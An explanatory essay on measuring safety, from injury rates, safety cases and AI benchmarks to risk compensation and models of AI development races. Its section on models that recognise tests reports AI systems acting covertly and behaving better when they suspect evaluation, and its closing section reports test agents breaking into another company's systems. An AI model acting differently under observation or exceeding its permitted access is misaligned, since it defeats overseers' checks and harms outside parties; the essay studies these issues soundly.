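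The usual measure of workplace safety in the United States is the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), which is the number of injuries serious enough to require a legal record for every 200,000 hours worked. A hundred full-time employees work about that many hours in a year. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell and colleagues (2021) analysed 17 years of these rates and found that 96% to 98% of the variation was random, and that the rate had no discernible association with deaths.

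A single company's injury rate can change a lot by chance. Suppose a builder's employees work two million hours in a year and have ten recordable injuries, a rate of 1.0. With only ten injuries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8. If the rate falls to 0.7 the next year, the manager may get a bonus for a drop that was probably luck. Hallowell and colleagues calculate that a company with a rate of 1.0 would need about 300 million hours of work to report it accurately to even one decimal place, far more than most companies have.

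Data from more working hours would make the injury rate more precise, but it would still mostly measure the risk of minor accidents rather than major ones. Slips on a wet floor and refinery explosions usually have different causes. On the day of the *Deepwater Horizon* explosion in 2010, which killed eleven workers, company executives were visiting the rig partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. One case doesn't prove much, since many rigs with good injury records never explode, but it does show that a crew can be careful about ladders and gloves while missing signs that gas is rising up the well.

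Minor injuries can still be good evidence about deaths that happen in the same way. If a warehouse's forklifts keep bumping into people, one will probably crush somebody eventually. A refinery manager would learn more about explosions by counting small gas leaks and failed valve tests than by counting twisted ankles.

### When an indicator becomes a target

Even a good indicator can stop working once people are rewarded for improving it. A company that pays a bonus for every month without an injury gives its workers a reason to be careful, but also a reason to hide a broken finger. Stopping a report is usually easier than repairing a machine, so the injury count may fall only because fewer injuries are reported.

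Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) compared official injury logs with medical claims at 38 American construction companies. Companies with a good safety climate, meaning that workers thought management took safety seriously, left 47% of eligible injuries out of their logs, while those with a poor climate left out 81%. If two such companies each had 100 eligible injuries, the first would record 53 and the second only 19, so the company with the poor climate would appear almost three times as safe. The study doesn't show that bonuses caused the difference, but it does show that comparing companies by their own injury logs can be misleading.

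Changes in reporting rules have a similar effect. Until 2025, according to IIHS, federal rules required driverless-car companies to report even a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. The new reporting threshold may therefore explain some of the fall in Waymo's crash rate, which the Los Angeles Times reports went from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. When IIHS examined 736 earlier driverless-car crashes, it judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police.

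One precaution is to choose events that are hard to hide or redefine, such as an air bag inflating. Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that set off an air bag in any vehicle. Another precaution is to separate reporting from blame. If a hospital stops punishing nurses who report mistakes, reports may double while patients become safer, because doctors can see which drugs people keep confusing. A manager who judged the hospital by its number of reports would try to reverse the change.

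### How a safety case works

If no single number can show that a system is safe, its makers can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain made safety cases mandatory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the *Piper Alpha* platform killed 167 people in 1988. Other industries use them too, including railways and nuclear power. Waymo uses one to decide whether its cars are ready to drive without a human driver, since crash statistics can only show afterwards whether that decision was right.

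Suppose a company wants to run a small driverless bus around a hospital. The safety case would begin with a claim that specifies what the bus will do, such as "The bus is acceptably safe to carry twelve seated passengers around the hospital grounds in daylight, at no more than 12 miles an hour." The writers would also have to define "acceptably safe", perhaps as a lower injury rate than the existing bus has.

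They would then list the hazards, such as hitting a pedestrian, trapping someone in the door or catching fire while charging. For each hazard, they would claim that the risk is low enough and break that claim into smaller ones. For pedestrians, the smaller claims might be that the bus detects people in time, brakes hard enough and stops safely when a sensor fails. Each of these needs evidence, such as braking tests or an analysis of what happens when a camera breaks.

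The most important part of a safety case is the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. A braking test on a dry track doesn't show that the bus will stop on wet leaves. The writers must test it on wet leaves, keep it indoors when the road is wet, or explain why the difference doesn't matter. They must also state their assumptions, for example that patients won't step out from behind parked ambulances, so that someone can check whether they remain true. An independent reviewer then looks for mistakes, and the company updates the case whenever the bus or its route changes.

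### The Nimrod

A safety case can include all of these parts and still be worthless. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official *Nimrod Review* (2009), called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Most of the people who worked on it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for more than thirty years, and they treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems presented its work as finished without telling its customer that it had left about 40% of the hazards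 "open" and 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful case would have found the danger and prevented the crew's deaths.

The thirty years of flying were some evidence that the aircraft was safe, but they couldn't rule out a rare combination of a leak and a hot pipe, or show what would happen as the seals aged. They also made the safety assessment seem pointless to the people doing it. An engineer who is sure that an aircraft is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will always find plenty on an aircraft with thousands of working parts.

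*Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) defines safety work as what people do for the sake of safety, such as holding meetings, filling in forms and writing safety cases, and the safety of work as how well people are protected from harm while they do their jobs. Safety work can improve the safety of work, as when a mechanic replaces a leaking seal, but it can also leave it unchanged, as when a consultant copies last year's risk assessment and changes the date.

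Rae and Provan argue that organisations often have little evidence that their safety work makes anyone safer. The work can continue anyway because it serves other purposes, such as reassuring customers, satisfying a regulator or showing employees that the company cares. Kroll and colleagues similarly call audits and documentation for AI models risk-reduction rituals when nobody has checked how these practices lead to safer outcomes.

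The main defence of safety cases is that writing one exposes gaps in people's knowledge. Engineers can believe for years that an alarm will wake the night operator, and discover that nobody has tested it only when they have to cite evidence. On this view, the Nimrod accident is a reason to do safety cases properly. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep them, but make them shorter and call them "risk cases", so that the writers would look for dangers instead of reassurance.

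This defence is plausible, but it depends on the writers being willing to find problems. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby recommend that writers search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and record how they dealt with each one. Choosing the reviewer before the work starts, and giving that reviewer the power to delay the project, should also help. Because accidents are rare, it is hard to measure how many of them any of this prevents.

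### What AI safety benchmarks measure

AI developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability benchmarks. They combined each model's results in subjects such as mathematics and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it.

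Scores on many of the safety tests closely followed the models' general capability. For example, more capable models generally did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. On some other tests, including ones for social bias and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), more capable models did little better or even did worse. Ren and colleagues warned of "safetywashing", in which companies present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety.

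The models in that study are now old, but the reasoning still applies. A benchmark can still be useful despite a close correlation. An agent that understands instructions better may well delete the wrong file less often, which makes it safer in that respect. But the same ability may let it do more damage if somebody misuses it, and the benchmark won't measure this. A high score also can't show that a developer's safety research worked if any larger model would have scored as well.

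*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) objects that benchmarks also usually test an AI system on its own, although people will often use it alongside their own judgement. On LabSafety Bench, a test of laboratory safety, no model identified more than 70% of hazards, so its developers concluded that current models were unsafe to use. Radpour replies that a model could still be a valuable second check. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and the model spots 70%, the two together will miss only 6% (20% × 30%), provided their misses are independent.

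That calculation is right only if the researcher and the model miss hazards independently. If the model misses 60% of the hazards that the researcher also misses, perhaps because those are the hardest ones, the pair will miss 12% of all hazards. If it misses all of them, it adds nothing. The researcher may also pay less attention because the model is there, which Radpour acknowledges. If their errors were independent, the researcher would have to miss more than two-thirds of the hazards for the pair to do worse than the researcher working alone. Radpour is therefore right that a score of 70% doesn't show whether the model is worth using. A benchmark would have to test people and models together to find out.

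### Models that recognise a test

The rule of three assumes that a test is like real use, which may be false if the system can tell the difference. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, recognised the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution only then. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it to.

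In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to read and reason about rules against "covert actions", such as secretly breaking an instruction or hiding relevant information from the user. In their tests, the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

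Some of this apparent thirtyfold improvement may disappear outside the tests, though the study couldn't show how much. The trained models remarked more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered the reasoning, models took fewer covert actions if it said that the situation was a test, and more if it said that it was real.

Later results suggest that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from September 2025, reports that in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, the model mentioned that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. In early 2026, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, the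 model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without attempting sabotage. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its rate of attempts is 1 in 1,000. But if it recognised 90% of the tests and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it behaves in real use, only the other 300 are evidence of its behaviour in real use, and the bound rises to 1 in 100. If it recognised all of them, the bound for real use is 100%, however many tests it passed.

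Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on real users' tasks. They can also look inside the model for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use, and monitor its behavior after release. But training the model until it passes these checks can hide a fault instead of removing it.

### Safety cases for AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to argue that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. The simplest argument is that the system isn't capable of causing one. If it is capable, the developer can argue that outside controls would stop it. If the controls might fail, the developer can argue that the system wouldn't attempt anything catastrophic even if it had the opportunity.

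These arguments need different evidence. To show that a model can't help somebody make a biological weapon, the developer must be confident that testers saw the model's best performance. To show that controls would stop an agent, a "red team" can try to get a deliberately malicious agent past them. This is probably the easiest claim to test, because the result doesn't depend on what the real agent is inclined to do, but the red team must be about as good at evading the controls as the real agent would be. The claim that a model wouldn't attempt a catastrophe is weakened the most if the model can tell when it is being tested.

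In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before training runs. Most earlier discussion of AI safety cases was about whether to release a finished model. But an agent with access to tools can also do damage during training or testing, so waiting until release to make a safety case may be too late.

A developer who writes a safety case before training a model can't test the model yet, so most of the evidence has to be about how earlier models behaved, which computers the new one will be able to reach, who will monitor it, and what result would make the developer stop. Each of these is open to the objection that the new model may be different. But the developer also has to say in advance what the model should be unable to do, so if it does one of those things halfway through training, everyone can see that the case was wrong. The Nimrod's engineers did not allow for their case to be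 shown wrong in this way.

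## When protection leads people to take more risk

Risk compensation is taking more risk because one is, or feels, better protected. A climber with a rope tries a harder route, which raises the chance of an accident per climb. A walker with a torch stays out after dark, which increases exposure to risk. Each may give up part of the safety that the equipment provided. A track test can't measure this effect in drivers, because it shows how quickly a car stops with better brakes but not how fast its owner will drive after noticing the difference.

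Risk compensation differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because someone else will bear the harm. For example, a driver might park on a rough street because an insurer would replace the car. Risk compensation also differs from complacency, a loss of vigilance that people usually don't notice in themselves.

### Partial offset or a target level of risk

Most researchers who write about risk compensation claim only that people sometimes use up part of a safety measure's benefit. In 1982, the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a much stronger theory, risk homeostasis, in which each person has a target level of risk that depends on the expected benefits and costs of acting dangerously and of acting cautiously. A commuter who is late for work gains more from speeding than a tourist does, and so has a higher target. If better brakes take the commuter's risk below that target,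 the commuter drives faster until the risk returns to it, much as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets too cold. If Wilde is right, people always offset about 100% of the benefit of measures like better brakes, and only measures that change how much risk people want to take, such as a discount for drivers without accidents, make anyone safer in the long run.

One of Wilde's main examples was Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Insurance claims fell by 40% and then returned to normal over about six weeks. Deaths also fell, and took up to two years to return to their old level. Wilde argued that drivers thought the roads had become more dangerous, took more care, and relaxed once they got used to the change. This is probably right, but drivers don't need a target level of risk to behave this way, since most people are careful while they are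 learning something new.

A driving-simulator experiment by Jackson and Blackman in 1994 gives Wilde better support. When the experimenters raised speed limits and lowered speeding fines, people drove faster but did not have more accidents. When they raised the cost of an accident, people had far fewer accidents without driving slower. But a crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so the level of risk people accept there may have little to do with their behaviour on a real road.

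The theory fits the evidence from real roads poorly. American traffic deaths per head fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012, mostly because of vehicle safety standards. Wilde's defenders can reply that the target level of risk must have fallen too. But unless they can measure the target separately, they could say the same about any fall in deaths, and the theory would no longer predict anything. The modest claim is easier to test, because a researcher can measure an offset and find that it is zero.

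### When people compensate

In *Risky Business* (2000), a review of the research, the road-safety specialist James Hedlund listed four conditions under which people are likely to respond to protection by taking more risk. They must notice the protection, be affected by it, have something to gain from the extra risk, and be free to take it.

Whether protection leads people to take more risk depends partly on whether they notice it, what they gain from the risk, and whether they are free to take it. Drivers notice better brakes at every junction, but few know that their steering column would collapse in a crash to protect their chest. A courier paid per parcel gains more from driving fast than a retired couple out for a drive. A train driver on a line with automatic speed control can't go faster, however safe the train is.

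In a well-known thought experiment, every steering wheel has a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest. Nearly everyone would drive more carefully, which suggests that people compensate for large and obvious changes in danger. Researchers disagree mainly about how much people compensate for the smaller changes that real safety measures bring.

### Seat belts

The economist Sam Peltzman started the modern debate with *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). From the mid-1960s, American law required new cars to have devices such as seat belts and padded dashboards. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without these devices. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to death rates from before the rules and used it to predict later death rates without them. Actual death rates were about as high as he predicted, so he concluded that the offset to the devices'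 benefit was "virtually complete". His figures over time also suggested that the rules had saved some people in cars at the cost of more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if drivers had become less careful.

Drivers would have needed to get into 20% more potentially fatal crashes to cancel the benefit estimated in the engineering studies. That is possible, but Peltzman inferred the increase from the gap between what engineers expected and his model's results, rather than observing it directly, so any error in the model would look like a change in driving. Leon Robertson reanalysed the data in 1977 and found many errors. He also found that the model failed to predict death rates even for years before the rules.

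Later researchers had better comparisons. Newfoundland began enforcing a seat-belt law in the early 1980s, and belt use there rose from 16% to 77%, while it hardly changed in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Lund and Zador (1984) measured speed, following distance, stopping at amber lights, and left turns in front of oncoming traffic in both provinces before and after the law. The changes were similar in the two provinces, except that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on expressways, the opposite of what risk compensation predicts.

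In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Einav (2003) analyzed data on seat belt use from every American state. Because states passed seat belt laws at different times, Cohen and Einav could separate the effect of belts from the general decline in traffic deaths. If wearing belts made drivers more reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died as belt use rose. They found no significant evidence of this and concluded that the laws clearly saved lives.

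They also found that belts saved considerably fewer lives than the government had estimated. This may be because the people who start wearing a belt when a new law requires it are more careful than those who ignore the law, such as a drunk driver doing 90 miles an hour. Belts would save few lives among these careful drivers because they were already unlikely to crash. The shortfall is therefore not necessarily a sign of hidden risk compensation.

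However, in a 1994 study with an instrumented car, Wiel Janssen found that people who didn't normally wear a seat belt drove faster and less carefully when they had to wear one. Some drivers probably do compensate a little, but the effect seems too small to show up in national road deaths.

### Anti-lock brakes and racing cars

Anti-lock brakes meet Hedlund's conditions much better than seat belts do. They stop the wheels from locking, so the driver can steer while braking hard, and drivers can feel the difference. In Munich, researchers followed a company's taxis, which were identical except that some had anti-lock brakes and the rest had ordinary ones. Over three years the taxis had 747 accidents. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference could easily have been due to chance.

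The researchers also sent observers to ride as passengers without telling the drivers. On these trips, drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more near-collisions. The Munich study is unusually convincing because it found both the lack of benefit and behaviour that could explain it. The following year, the company made drivers pay part of the cost of repairs, and accidents fell sharply in both groups. That suggests the drivers could have taken more care all along but had little reason to.

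The study doesn't show that anti-lock brakes are useless everywhere. Taxi drivers earn more by driving faster and know their cars very well, so they are more likely to compensate than most people. For motorcycles, IIHS found in 2010 that models with anti-lock brakes were 37% less likely to be in a fatal crash than the same models without them. A locked wheel often throws a motorcyclist off, so these brakes prevent a kind of accident that a rider can't easily bring back by riding a little faster. (The riders who paid extra for them may also have been more careful to begin with.)

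Racing drivers have even more to gain from taking risks. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007), Sobel and Nesbit studied NASCAR, the main American stock-car racing series. They measured car safety by the chance that a driver in a crash would be injured, and found that drivers crashed more often as that chance fell. The extra crashes offset only part of the benefit. Pope and Tollison (2010) also found more accidents after NASCAR required drivers to wear head and neck restraints.

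Going 5% faster would win almost any race but saves an ordinary driver perhaps a minute on the way to work. Racing drivers therefore gain much more from extra speed, so NASCAR is good evidence that risk compensation exists but a poor guide to its usual size.

### Helmets, masks and vaccines

In 2019, Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists take more risks when they wear a helmet. Eighteen found no support for the idea, three had mixed results and two supported it. In many of the studies, people with helmets rode more safely, perhaps because cautious people are more likely to buy helmets.

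An experiment can avoid that problem by having the same person ride with and without a helmet. Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg (2011) did this and found that regular helmet users rode more slowly without one, while people who didn't usually wear one rode at about the same speed either way. A compulsory helmet law gives protection to people who didn't have it, which may therefore have a different effect from taking it away from people who rely on it.

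A cyclist's helmet can also lead other people to take more risk. The psychologist Ian Walker recorded about 2,500 vehicles overtaking him in England and found that drivers passed 8.5 centimetres closer when he wore a helmet. The average gap was more than a metre, so it is unclear whether the closer passing made him less safe. Walker and the statistician Jake Olivier have also disagreed about how to analyse the data.

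Olivier and Creighton found in a 2017 meta-analysis that, among cyclists who had crashed, helmets cut the odds of a serious head injury by 69%. Wearing a helmet would have to make cyclists crash about three times as often to cancel that benefit, and no study has found an increase close to that size.

During the Covid pandemic, some officials worried that people wearing masks would stop keeping their distance. Yan and colleagues (2021) used location data from mobile phones and found that Americans spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home once their state required masks. They spent some of that time at restaurants, where people take their masks off to eat. But states chose when to introduce the rules, and other things may have changed at the same time. In a randomised experiment in Germany with 300 people, Seres and colleagues found that people stood further from somebody who was wearing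 a mask. Both results could be right, because the experiment tested how people react to a mask rather than how its wearer behaves.

Some people had a similar worry that vaccinating teenagers against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer, would lead them to take more sexual risks. Kasting and colleagues covered about twenty studies in a 2016 review, and none of the studies that looked at behaviour or infections found that vaccinated people took more risks. This fits Hedlund's conditions, because fear of a cancer they might get decades later probably kept few teenagers from having sex.

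The daily pills that protect against HIV are different, because many of the people who take them had been using condoms out of fear of HIV. Traeger and colleagues (2018) combined studies of gay and bisexual men taking the pills. Most of the studies that looked at condom use found more sex without condoms, and the odds of rectal chlamydia rose by about 59%. However, the pills prevent about 99% of sexually transmitted HIV infections in people who take them as prescribed. Exposure to HIV would have to reach about a hundred times its old level to cancel that protection, so people can take more risk and still keep most of the benefit.

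### How large the offset usually is

Nobody has a representative sample of safety measures, so we don't know how often each outcome occurs. In the studies above, the most common result is no detectable offset, followed by a partial one. When researchers find an offset, it is generally less than half of the direct benefit. The Munich taxis are the strongest evidence for a full offset. None of these studies clearly shows a measure backfiring because people took more risk.

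These results could understate the effect, because people may take years to notice that a machine has become safer and change their habits. A twelve-month study would measure the benefit but miss some of the added risk-taking. But journalists are more likely to write about a helmet that makes cyclists reckless than about one that works, so most people have probably heard of more cases of safety measures backfiring than the evidence supports.

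### One AI developer

The economist Philip Trammell has shown that safety work can backfire even if the person taking the risk is perfectly rational and has no competitors. In his model, an AI developer decides how capable a system to release. Others have already done an amount of safety work *S*, and the developer then chooses a level of capability *C*. More capability is more valuable but also more likely to cause a catastrophe, and more safety work makes any given capability less dangerous. In the simplest version, the probability of survival is:

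**survival = e^(−C/S)**

With no capability, survival is certain. Doubling the safety work lets the developer double the capability without changing the chance of survival.

If everyone survives, the developer's payoff is *C* + *k*, and after a catastrophe it is zero. The number *k* is therefore how much better the developer considers life without the AI system than a catastrophe. The expected payoff is:

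**(C + k) × e^(−C/S)**

A small increase in capability raises the first factor by a proportion of 1/(*C* + *k*) for each unit, and lowers the second by a proportion of 1/*S*. The developer keeps adding capability until these are equal, which happens when *C* = *S* − *k*. (If *S* is less than *k*, any capability is too dangerous, and the developer chooses none.) Putting this choice back into the formula for survival gives:

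**survival = e^(−1 + k/S)**

When *k* is positive, more safety work makes *k*/*S* smaller and survival less likely. If *k* is 1, the chance of survival falls from 100% when *S* is 1 to 61% when *S* is 2 and 47% when *S* is 4. If *k* is zero, the offset is exactly 100%, and the chance of survival stays at 37% at any level of safety work. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if *k* is negative, which would mean the developer considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe.

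Safety work can make survival less likely in this model, which seems paradoxical, because it lets the developer get more capability for the same risk. Shoppers often buy more carrots when the price falls, and the developer similarly pursues more capability, enough to reduce the overall chance of survival.

The developer's choice is rational, because its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.2 and then 1.9 as *S* goes from 1 to 2 to 4. But for someone who gets the same value from capability and values life without AI at 5 instead of 1, the expected payoff falls from 5 to about 3.6 and then recovers only to 3.8. The safety work has therefore helped the developer but harmed people who were happier without AI.

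In this model, exaggerating what a safety technique can do is dangerous even if the technique works to some extent. If *S* is really 2 but the developer believes it is 4, the developer will choose a capability of 3 instead of 1, and the chance of survival will be 22% instead of 61%.

The most questionable assumption is that more capability is always worth having, without limit. Suppose instead that capability above 3 has no further value, perhaps because customers have no use for it. The developer will then stop at 3, and any further safety work goes entirely into survival:

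| Safety work (*S*) | Capability, no limit | Survival, no limit | Capability, limit of 3 | Survival, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

With the limit, the chance of survival first falls and then rises. Trammell thinks something similar happened with aircraft. The Wright brothers' first machines were so dangerous that hardly anybody flew, and there were few crashes. Aircraft then became safe enough for wide use, and more people died in them. Later improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight, because saving five minutes isn't worth much to a passenger and an airline therefore gains very little by flying recklessly.

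The model therefore predicts that safety work will backfire mainly when danger is making people hold back a lot. A developer already going as fast as it can cannot speed up in response, so safety work just makes it safer. Trammell takes no firm position on whether the effect is large for AI, but suspects it could grow if future systems offer enormous benefits and pose enormous risks.

### Several developers

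Competition gives developers another reason to use a safety gain to build more capable systems. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model in which each company chooses between a safer system and one that performs better and is more likely to beat its rivals. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance less risky, but the companies can respond by choosing a higher level.

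Suppose two companies each have a system with a 4% chance of causing a disaster, and a breakthrough cuts this to 2%. To win customers, one company raises its system's performance until the risk is back at 4%. The other does the same to keep up, so neither gains an advantage. Users have a better product, but people who never use it face as much danger as before.

As in Trammell's model, the result changes when the companies reach a limit. If higher performance would be prohibitively expensive, they can't use the breakthrough to get more of it, so they become safer. Modeling Cooperation point out the odd implication that safety research may help most when companies don't care much about safety, because those companies are already near the limit. Companies that are somewhat careful have more room to become less careful, so a small improvement may not make them any safer, while a large one still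 does. But the limit could move if the breakthrough also helps researchers build more powerful systems.

Total risk can even rise in this model, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The improvement would have to work equally well at all levels of performance, and the winner of the race would have to depend on performance in a particular mathematical way. The first condition seems especially doubtful for AI. A technique that stops a chatbot from insulting people may do nothing to control an agent that can run a company. The same doubt applies to Trammell's simplest formula, which assumes that safety work scales up without limit.

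Cheaper computing power, like cheaper safety, can affect a race. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied what happens when computing power becomes cheaper and companies divide it between safety and performance. Their "safety tax" is the extra cost of a safe system over an equally capable unsafe one. If that cost rises quickly enough with performance, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely, because companies buy more of both but not enough safety to offset the added risk. A government that subsidised computing for all companies to encourage safety research might therefore increase the risk of disaster.

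### How much a race might give back

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the effect with a model in which three companies race from AI that automates the work of machine-learning engineers to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research. In the starting scenario, the companies use half their computing power for capability, the race takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

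Gan then makes safety research 25% more productive. If the companies kept using 50% of their computing power for capability, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise that share to 61%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66%, so the faster race offsets about a quarter of the gain. For larger improvements in safety research, up to a doubling, the offset stays between 26% and 34%.

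The companies speed up because waiting has become less useful. A month's delay gives safety researchers time to make later models less dangerous, but if they have already removed much of the danger, another month removes less. A racing company also bears only part of the risk it creates, and loses ground to its rivals if it waits. In the starting scenario, it would accept another month's delay only if this cut the accumulated risk by at least 0.083, on a scale where a 75% chance of catastrophe is 1.39. Under a common rule that maximised the companies' joint payoff, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough. The race would then take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%.

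The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan adjusted the strength of competition until companies chose to spend half their computing power on capability, so these numbers aren't forecasts. Each company must also choose one level of spending for the whole race, so it can't slow down after a frightening accident. But the model shows that an offset can be substantial and still leave most of the benefit, and it suggests that a limit on speed would achieve far more than better safety research alone. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies promised safety controls and audits. The Accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in the model it could reduce the danger but wouldn't slow the race.

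*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a more optimistic model of safety research, in which two firms face a safety threshold that rises steadily as researchers learn more. Systems below the threshold are harmless, but those above it may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The firms can race, or pace themselves by staying at the threshold. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms that stay at the threshold can then grow faster, so they give up less by not racing.

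In the simplest case, suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, while crossing the threshold brings a constant yearly risk of disaster. If the threshold rises at half of racing speed, pacing brings growth of 5% a year, and both firms do better by pacing when the risk is above about 5% a year. If the threshold rises at 80% of racing speed, pacing is better when the risk is above about 2% a year. Even when pacing would be better for both, each firm may race if it expects the other to.

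The effect of safety work therefore depends on what it changes. If it raises how fast firms can safely develop AI, firms lose less by holding back. If it only makes going too fast less dangerous, it weakens their main reason to hold back, since Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low. A reliable way to check a model's motives before release might do the first, and a plan for limiting the damage after an agent escapes might do the second. The second kind of work may still be worth doing, because it helps if firms were going to race anyway.

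### A race between people

Few experiments have tested how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports on 338 people who played a simple online game in pairs. Each player represented a company and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player forward 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a large prize.

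Unsafe choices also made it more likely that a player who won or tied would lose everything earned in the game. For a player who always chose the unsafe option, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that those with a greater taste for risk would make more unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction.

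The first result is a small piece of evidence against risk compensation. Lowering the risk from 90% to 60% makes the same behaviour a third less dangerous, much as a safety measure would, but players didn't make significantly more unsafe choices. They may not have thought carefully about the difference, since both risks are very high. Unsafe choices seemed more common in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, but the difference wasn't significant once they accounted for how each game had developed.

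They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. When the two players were level and a player's own last move had been safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80% to 90%. Players who were ahead tended to be more careful, but the evidence for this was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included.

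The title overstates these results. The researchers found the patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they say the patterns don't establish cause and effect. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. Players could also lose only their own winnings, whereas an AI company might endanger people outside the race. Still, the models of competition suggest that people would copy a rival's unsafe move, and such copying would help explain how one company's response to a safety gain could spread to the others.

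### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known possible case of risk compensation in AI. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Researchers developed RLHF partly to make AI systems do what people want, which is a central aim of AI safety. The method also made language models much more useful. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

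In November 2022, Meta put a language model called Galactica online and took it down after three days because it produced convincing nonsense about science. Two weeks after Galactica's launch, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Critics of RLHF argue that by making models polite and reliable enough to sell, safety researchers helped start the commercial race they now worry about.

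Paul Christiano, one of the main developers of RLHF, defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that it was a natural first step towards harder alignment problems and that others would probably have developed something similar soon anyway. Researchers who study how models deceive or flatter their users now have real examples to work with, partly because RLHF produced models that follow instructions.

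The two sides are partly talking about different effects. RLHF may have caused risk compensation by making developers feel safe enough to release models they would otherwise have kept back. It may also have made the models better products, which would have given developers a reason to release more of them even if nobody felt safer. The second effect was probably larger, since a model that ignores its instructions is hard to sell whether or not it is dangerous. Critics can still count the extra exposure against the research, but if most of it came from better products, it is weaker evidence that making AI safer makes developers reckless.

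How much risk RLHF added or removed is also hard to estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. If rivals would have found the same method six months later, its developers brought the race forward by at most about six months, and the research that followed also started earlier. If nobody else would have found it for five years, both effects are much larger. The argument about timing is therefore not enough to show whether the method did more good than harm.

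### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 provide some evidence about whether AI developers change their speed in response to danger. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents being tested on their hacking abilities broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

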